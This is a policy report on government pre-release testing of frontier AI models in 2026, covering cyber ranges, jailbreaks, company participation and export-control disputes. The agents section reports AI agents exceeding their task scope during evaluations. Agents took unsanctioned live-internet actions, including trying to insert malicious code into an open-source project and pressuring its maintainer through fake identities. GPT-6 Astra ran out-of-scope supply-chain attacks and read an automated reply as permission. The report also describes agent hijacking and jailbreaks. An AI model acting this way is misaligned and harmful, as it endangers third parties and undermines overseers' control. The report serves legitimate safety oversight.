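| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
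| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Some of these figures have changed between publications. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts in the institute's first review of the model, but the figure in May was three. In that first review, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks, slightly behind GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Mythos Preview had scored 73% in the April review. The institute may have added runs or changed its selection of tasks. Either way, differences this small are a poor basis for ranking two models.

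Zero Energy, the newest range, was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones, which is a weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new range as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped to review its design. The work took five months. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

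The models began on a machine with network access but no login credentials. Their goal was to get the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the part of the network that held the fictional company's research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), they had no further instructions. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for a single fast run.

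UK AISI called the result a floor for the models' abilities, since a better harness, a larger budget or some human help could improve it. But several conditions made the attack easier. No human defenders were watching, one of Windows' credential protections was off, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as acknowledging that the models effectively started with the network already compromised. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. It did not test whether they could avoid a competent security team.

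UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, too late to affect OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September. The result's visible effect was on the advice Britain gives potential victims. Peter Haigh of the NCSC urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He conceded that his advice was more urgent but not new.

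### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

There are fewer published numbers on biology and chemistry. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and watch whether it gets in, but they cannot let it help somebody make a pathogen, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as answers to scientific questions. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, found that some models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and made higher-level laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Besides knowledge, an attacker would need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon.

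The institute has also studied ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data. Filtering worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the finished model further on their own data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so filtering may delay misuse without preventing it.

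By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its specialists were taking longer to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of harmful request. The time they needed had risen from minutes to several hours over several model generations. This improvement would deter a casual user but do less to stop a determined group, and once somebody finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

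The most detailed account of a government test leading to a fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI staff red-teamed the product, meaning they attacked it to find weaknesses. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined these flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that an agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

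OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the testing of ChatGPT Agent as an example of rapid feedback that helped the company fix vulnerabilities. It also credits joint red-teaming with strengthening OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had every reason to describe the partnership favourably, but its account of ChatGPT Agent is specific enough to be credible, because the company admits to particular flaws and gives the attack's success rate. The case is only partly an example of pre-deployment evaluation, because CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked but red-teamed the released product. Customers were therefore using a version with the flaws for some time.

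The British claims are larger and less specific. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, cite a government annual report and credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations. That count doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed. Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the institute's work with developers included fixing vulnerabilities before models were widely used. Developers probably make many fixes without announcing them, since describing a jailbreak can help people use it. The rise from minutes to hours is consistent with such fixes, but companies also improve safeguards for their own reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement the government tests caused.

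### CAISI's reports and the Chinese models

CAISI's predecessor published its first results jointly with UK AISI. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that autumn they evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results in November and December. UK AISI's short summaries of the two exercises mention no fix or delay, though short summaries might omit them. The exercises showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model, which any common benchmark between them would require.

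CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased at that point. NIST did not say why they were unreleased. The developers may not have been ready to launch, so the models' status does not show that bad results kept them off the market.

Some of CAISI's best-documented work is on Chinese models. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, it combined scores from nine widely used public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and added its own test, PortBench, in which models must rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. These tests measure general ability more than danger. The agreements with American companies also have a similar purpose, since NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among their aims.

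In a joint preliminary assessment published in July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. UK AISI also compared open and closed models more generally that month. It found that the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

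These figures are relevant to the August framework's exclusion of open-weight models. If the gap holds, officials who review a closed model have roughly four to seven months to prepare before an open one can do the same things. A hospital can patch its computers in that time, but it may not be able to replace old systems that no longer receive patches. Testing cannot change an open model once its weights are public.

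### Agents that exceed their instructions

UK AISI has been interested in models acting by themselves since its early days. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, a description of its approach listed the ability of AI systems to copy themselves online and to persuade or deceive people. For a long time the results were fairly reassuring. The December 2025 trends report noted early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

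That changed in July 2026 because of the institute's own testing. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the following month that agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute had run seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, and in ten of those attempts agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

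In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert. The activity began on 25 July and went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. Staff then stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

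UK AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The institute also identified mistakes of its own. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within the permitted scope. But the faulty prompt was not the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

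The institute had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. An earlier warning came in April, when the institute reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during the companies' own evaluations. Government testers are therefore not unusually careless, but containment matters more for them because they ask for models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

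UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. The models that attacked Zero Energy had no internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools.

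Another solution is to simulate the internet as well. UK AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a test that resembled the July incident. The model carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, against simulated targets outside the scope of its task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the test. After the institute rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to certain local systems, the attacks still happened occasionally.

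Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did, so it was not simply more reckless than they were. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra also noticed signs that it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behaviour. The institute considered this the main limitation of the test.

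OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In Astra's system card, the model's published safety documentation, OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket, a security company, reports in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI also found Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

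Both sets of results could be correct, because a model might keep to its limits in most ordinary work and still exceed them in a scenario resembling a known failure. Differences in skill may also affect the British percentages, which count completed attacks, because a more skilful model will complete more of those it attempts. The British review identified a specific situation in which the newer model did worse, which OpenAI's averages would not have revealed.

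OpenAI released Astra anyway. The system card described outside evaluations in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, but Socket pointed out that the launch announcement omitted these findings. UK AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour in the public version. It added that developers may also need isolated environments and monitoring, and that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

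## Which companies take part, which stay out, and why

OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, though no law required it to. Anthropic and Google have also shared unreleased models with government testers. Other large developers have either signed a testing agreement, with no public sign that they then shared a model, or only sent someone to a meeting. The table below separates these levels of participation as of early December 2026. "Confirmed" means a company or government has announced it, and "reported" means it comes from journalists or their sources. An "unknown" may still be a yes, since a company can share a model without announcing it.

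| Developer | CAISI agreement | UK AISI access | White House meeting, 4 August | Submitted a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed, 2024 | Confirmed | Reported | Confirmed, both countries |
| OpenAI | Confirmed, 2024 | Confirmed | Reported | Confirmed, both countries |
| Google DeepMind | Confirmed, 2026 | Confirmed | Reported | Confirmed in the US, reported in Britain |
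| Microsoft | Confirmed, 2026 | Agreement confirmed | Reported | Unknown |
| xAI | Confirmed, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Reported | Unknown |
| Nvidia | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Reported | Unknown |
| Amazon | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral (France) | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
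| Cohere (Canada) | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (China) | None announced by May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Five developers have agreements with CAISI, but only three are publicly known to have handed over a specific model before launch. Microsoft also has a testing agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The agreements allow officials to test Microsoft's and xAI's models, but are not evidence that any testing has taken place.

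Meta was not taking part when CAISI announced its newest agreements in May, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab now was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scores 154.6 on it, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, from the same month, scores 148.9. The margins of error overlap, but it would be hard to argue from these figures that xAI is a frontier lab and Meta is not.

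A company's attendance at the 4 August meeting is weaker evidence of participation than an agreement would be. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that the White House announced no agreements and that no participant had publicly described one. The guest list is also incomplete. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, counted more than ten companies, all American, so Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers were probably absent. Press accounts did not name xAI, which signed the September accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

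### What a developer gains

Microsoft has given one of the clearest reasons for joining. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The help appears to be free, since NIST's announcement mentions no fee. CAISI's help is probably most valuable where officials know things the company does not. A developer cannot easily test its model against attack methods the government keeps secret, but CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developer may learn that its model has a problem without learning exactly why officials are worried.

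Some developers also want to sell to the government. The administration has not publicly made participation a condition of federal contracts or research funding. Campus Technology argues that the administration could still use both to put pressure on companies, along with export controls and access to classified work. If federal buyers came to expect a review, a company with large government contracts would have little choice but to take part.

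A developer might also cooperate in the hope of avoiding harsher intervention later, though the evidence that this works is poor. Anthropic had worked with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic made changes to address the department's objections. Its existing contacts in government may have helped it do so quickly, but they did not prevent the restrictions.

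Influence over the rules is a better-documented benefit. *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, 2026) reports that the major AI companies worked closely with the White House on both the executive order and the framework. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They asked that developers be able to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. But Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports may be right if the companies had commented on an early draft but not seen the final text.

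OpenAI was lobbying for a single national process and also hoped it would be fast. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote just before the meeting that he wanted defined criteria and timelines, and a process that let companies deploy models "safely and quickly". A company that expects officials to take an interest in its model anyway might well prefer a review with a known end date.

### What a review costs

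Engineers and security staff have to prepare the model for a review, set up access and answer questions. Large developers already employ people who can do this, but a company with 40 staff might have to take engineers off its product. A review also adds to the risk of a leak, because more people have access to the unreleased model and the developer has to rely on the government's security as well as its own.

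Developers also have reason to fear what officials will do with anything the testers find, because the executive order leaves the government's other powers over a release intact. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August asking, among other things, what appeal or remedy developers would have. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Fortune that the White House was concocting a "de facto licensing regime".

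A company that fears bad findings may skip review, but the government and everyone else can still test the model after launch. By then the company can no longer fix a dangerous ability in private, and it may have to withdraw a product that customers are using. Fear of bad findings is therefore a stronger reason to skip review if the company expects nobody to find the problem later.

Delay is easier to put a number on. Epoch AI looked at how long each model stayed at the top of its index before a better one appeared. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks, or 49 days. A 30-day review that held up the release by the full 30 days would use up

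30 ÷ 49 ≈ 61%

of a typical lead. But this treats the developer as idle during the review. Before a launch, it usually still has to finish its own safety tests, write documentation and prepare its servers. Only the days left over count as delay:

share of lead lost = (days of review − days of overlap) ÷ days at the top.

With 20 days of overlap, the loss falls to 10 ÷ 49, or about 20%. If the developer needs the whole month for its own preparations, the review adds no delay. But officials reportedly prefer to review nearly finished models, which leaves the developer with less preparation to do during the review.

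The seven-week figure probably exaggerates how much of its lead a company would lose through a month's delay, because Epoch AI counts leads by model rather than by company. OpenAI's o3-pro took the top spot on 10 June 2025 and held it for 58 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5, which led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. By then OpenAI had led for at least 119 days, and a month is about 25% of that. A new model also becomes the leader in the index with any higher score, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and customers may not notice an improvement that small. A month's delay also postpones sales, though, which matters even to a company that was never going to lead the index.

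*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the five, only Meta rejected the premise of pre-release review. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed that companies instead give the government partly trained models and help from technical staff during training.

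The claim about the national lead looks exaggerated. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, from China's Z.ai, was 6–7 months behind the closed models. Delaying every American release by a month would shorten a seven-month gap to six. The loss would grow only if reviews also slowed work on the next model. A month matters much more between American companies, which are often only weeks apart.

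Zuckerberg's alternative has some merit, since officials would hear about a model's abilities earlier and the developer would lose little time. But it has the usual drawback of early testing, which is that the released model may be quite different from the one tested.

### When each company waits for the other

The 61% figure also applies only if competitors release on schedule. If every developer waited 30 days, each model would come out a month late but hold the lead for as long as before. How much a company loses by waiting for a review therefore depends on whether its competitors wait too.

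Suppose developers A and B finish equally good models on the same day. Let v be the net value of a review to each developer when both submit. Let g be the value of launching first while the other waits, and suppose the developer that waits loses g.

| | B submits | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A submits | A gets v; B gets v | A gets v − g; B gets g |
| A skips | A gets g; B gets v − g | Both get 0 |

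If B submits, A gets v by submitting and g by skipping. If B skips, A gets v − g by submitting and 0 by skipping. In both cases A does better by skipping whenever g is larger than v, and the same is true of B. With v = 2 and g = 3, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both skip and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had submitted.

A law that requires both companies to submit gives each a payoff of 2. They could reasonably support such a law even though each would skip a voluntary review. A penalty for skipping, p, can have the same effect without a direct order. Submitting becomes the better choice once p exceeds g − v, which is 1 here. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a chance at a federal contract.

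However, the penalty encourages companies to take part only if it depends on skipping the review. If officials are just as likely to restrict the models of a company that cooperates, p is subtracted from the payoff of both choices and doesn't affect the decision. Anthropic's experience in June would not encourage a competitor to submit a model in the hope of avoiding restrictions.

A shorter delay also encourages companies to take part. If 20 of the 30 days overlap with the developer's own preparations, its competitor gets a head start of 10 days instead of 30. If the value of the head start shrinks in proportion, g falls from 3 to 1, which is less than v, so both companies submit voluntarily. This may partly explain why five American developers signed agreements without a law requiring them to, but they may also have feared what the government would do if they refused.

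In practice, companies release models repeatedly, so a company that skips one review has to consider how its competitors will respond at the next release. It may not know whether a competitor has submitted a model, because the August framework is secret. Some developers can also wait more easily than others. A 30-day delay would have used up less than 9% of GPT-4's lead, but a company three weeks ahead of its nearest competitor would lose first place.

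A rule that covers A and B also does little about competition from a third company it doesn't cover. If C releases open-weight models that the framework exempts, A and B both lose 30 days relative to C. Finally, the payoffs count only the effects on the companies. A review that leaves both developers worse off could still be worthwhile if it prevented a serious attack on a hospital.

### Developers outside the room

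Companies are outside the review for different reasons, and some had no say in it. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Forlini reported that a variety of smaller companies attended, but did not name them. Either way, most small developers were not there, and Semafor pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. They would have to decide whether to join a scheme without having seen its terms.

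It is unclear whom such a company should ask. NIST announced in May that the Commerce Secretary had designated CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing. But just before the August meeting, people at AI companies told Gold that the administration had not put anyone in charge of dealing with them. A small developer could still approach CAISI, since its role has been announced publicly. Larger companies also have lobbyists who can find out what has not been announced.

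The framework as reported spares open-weight developers the delay but gives them no way to earn the government's approval. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some companies release both open and closed models. Meta, which attended the August meeting, released Muse Spark Open in October and called it the most powerful American open-source model available, according to The News International's *Meta releases Muse Spark for Mac-optimized AI* (2026). OpenAI and Google have also published open weights. A large developer can therefore have one model reviewed and release another that is exempt, but a company that makes only open models cannot do both.

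Some supporters of open models think their safety benefits get too little credit. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is a reasonable one for publishing weights, but it is less persuasive for publishing them without a review, because defenders could use the model just as well a month later.

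Chinese developers are unlikely to join, because it is hard to imagine Beijing letting a company hand an unreleased model to the American government. American and British officials can and do test published weights without the developer's help. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Officials can learn from these tests what to expect, but the tests begin too late to change the release.

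Mistral and Cohere are in a different position, since France and Canada are American allies. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies are to consider evaluations by their home governments, so its first duty would be to France. An American review could still affect both companies if their customers came to see it as a mark of quality. In a blog post about who gets to define the rules for AI, Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere among the competitors that have pushed back against the leading companies' calls for regulation.

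A serious objection is that the companies that helped draft the framework are the ones it reviews, and they compete with companies that had no part in drafting it. The only concession publicly attributed to their joint comments concerns A/B testing. It would help any developer and does not look like an attempt to keep competitors out. But the text is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether there were other concessions.

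One reply is that very few models are near the threshold, so most outsiders have nothing to submit and lose nothing by missing a briefing. The available evidence partly supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic models hold all six of the longest leads that Epoch AI lists, and the best open-weight models are months behind on cyber tasks. But nobody outside the government knows where the threshold is. If it stays fixed, much smaller companies could have models as capable as today's leaders within a year, and would face rules they did not help write. Wherever the threshold is, a small developer could also lose a sale because its competitor's model has been through a government review and its own has not.

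## Why companies complained of inconsistent review in 2026

The companies with the closest contacts in Washington also complained about the reviews. Between 9 June and 21 July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all already had testing agreements with CAISI, each announced a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic received a legal order, OpenAI received a request, and Google voluntarily limited access to its model.

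### An order to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak.

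Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence "until further notice" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

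The document was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

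Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had previously applied export controls to model weights but apparently never to a model itself. It had also treated remote access to software as outside export controls in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

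Administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government's letter contained no specific evidence, and Anthropic said that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

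Accounts also differ on how Anthropic behaved. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and that it had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source added that officials, without giving details, had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In both accounts, officials made a request before Commerce sent the order.

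The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to about 100 listed organisations. The letter said the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

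By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to hunt for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. None of these conditions appeared in Anthropic's description of the first letter, so the company had to learn through negotiation what would satisfy the department.

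### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was Sol. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put the number of partners at around 20. OpenAI released the models widely on 9 July.

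No reported jailbreak or attack preceded the request. OpenAI cited no law requiring it to comply and did not name the office that had asked. The published evidence about the risk came from OpenAI, which called Sol its most capable cyber model. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework.

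Accounts differ on who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House later insisted it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Bloomberg's report and the White House's statement could both be true if officials vetted the early customers but let OpenAI decide when to release the model widely.

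### Google's limited release

Google gave the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model, which finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, before announcing it on 21 July. At first, only governments and trusted partners would get access, through Google's code security tool. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presents this restriction as Google's own choice, made because attackers could use the model as well as defenders, and mentions neither a government test nor a government request. Google introduced two less specialised models the same day without such a restriction, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026).

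Officials may have had more influence than the post suggests. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 1 July that Google had been talking to the government before releasing coding models with more advanced cyber capabilities. But there is no public evidence that those talks delayed the release or changed who got access.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Google: 3.5 Flash Cyber |
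|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a jailbreak, after launch | OpenAI's preview for officials, before launch | Google's submission, before launch |
| Legal instrument | Export-control letter | None; a request | None known |
| Deciding office | Commerce Department | Not named | Google |
| Stated evidence | No specifics in the letter | None from the government; OpenAI's own tests | None from the government; Google's own tests |
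| Length | 18 days of controls | 13 days of limited access | No government delay known |
| Exit condition | New classifier and commitments on security, standards and reporting | None published | None; Google said access would expand over time |

### Like models and unlike treatment

Anthropic complained mainly that the government had held Fable 5 to a standard no competitor could meet. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". UK AISI had earlier bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, which supports the claim that all safeguards are vulnerable.

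The three companies' own figures are not enough to establish whether their models were equally dangerous. OpenAI compared Sol with Anthropic's older model, Mythos Preview, on the ExploitBench benchmark. Google reported results on the CyberGym benchmark and on its own tests, one of which left out Anthropic models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 because their safeguards blocked the tasks. Google also reported that 3.5 Flash Cyber had written a completely reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's production services. As the companies describe them, this was a more serious demonstration than the one that led to Fable 5 being restricted. But Google was offering its model to selected users, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

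Commerce also let Anthropic's Mythos 5 return but kept Fable 5 blocked for four more days, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. This was probably because Mythos 5 was going to organisations the department had listed, while Fable 5 would be open to anyone with an account. If so, the department cared more about who the users were than about which version was harder to misuse. That rule is defensible, but companies had to guess it because Commerce did not explain its decision.

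### Disagreements between agencies

Anthropic had been dealing with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies. Axios reported that these bodies were "sometimes at odds". Officials were already divided over Anthropic in May, when Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described some working to phase out the company's models within six months while others worked to give more agencies access to them.

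Commerce sent its June letter without review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters do not need their formal approval, so Commerce could act within days without another department checking its judgement.

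Committee members asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the model itself. He said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce restricted a model whose protections its own specialists rated highly. Anthropic does not say when CAISI ran the tests, so CAISI's staff may have reached that view only after the letter went out. CAISI has not published an assessment that would settle this.

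CAISI may also have lacked the resources to assess every model to the same depth. Its operating budget was $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it would need $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI Action Plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that the government had "sidelined" CAISI and CISA.

### Requests backed by orders

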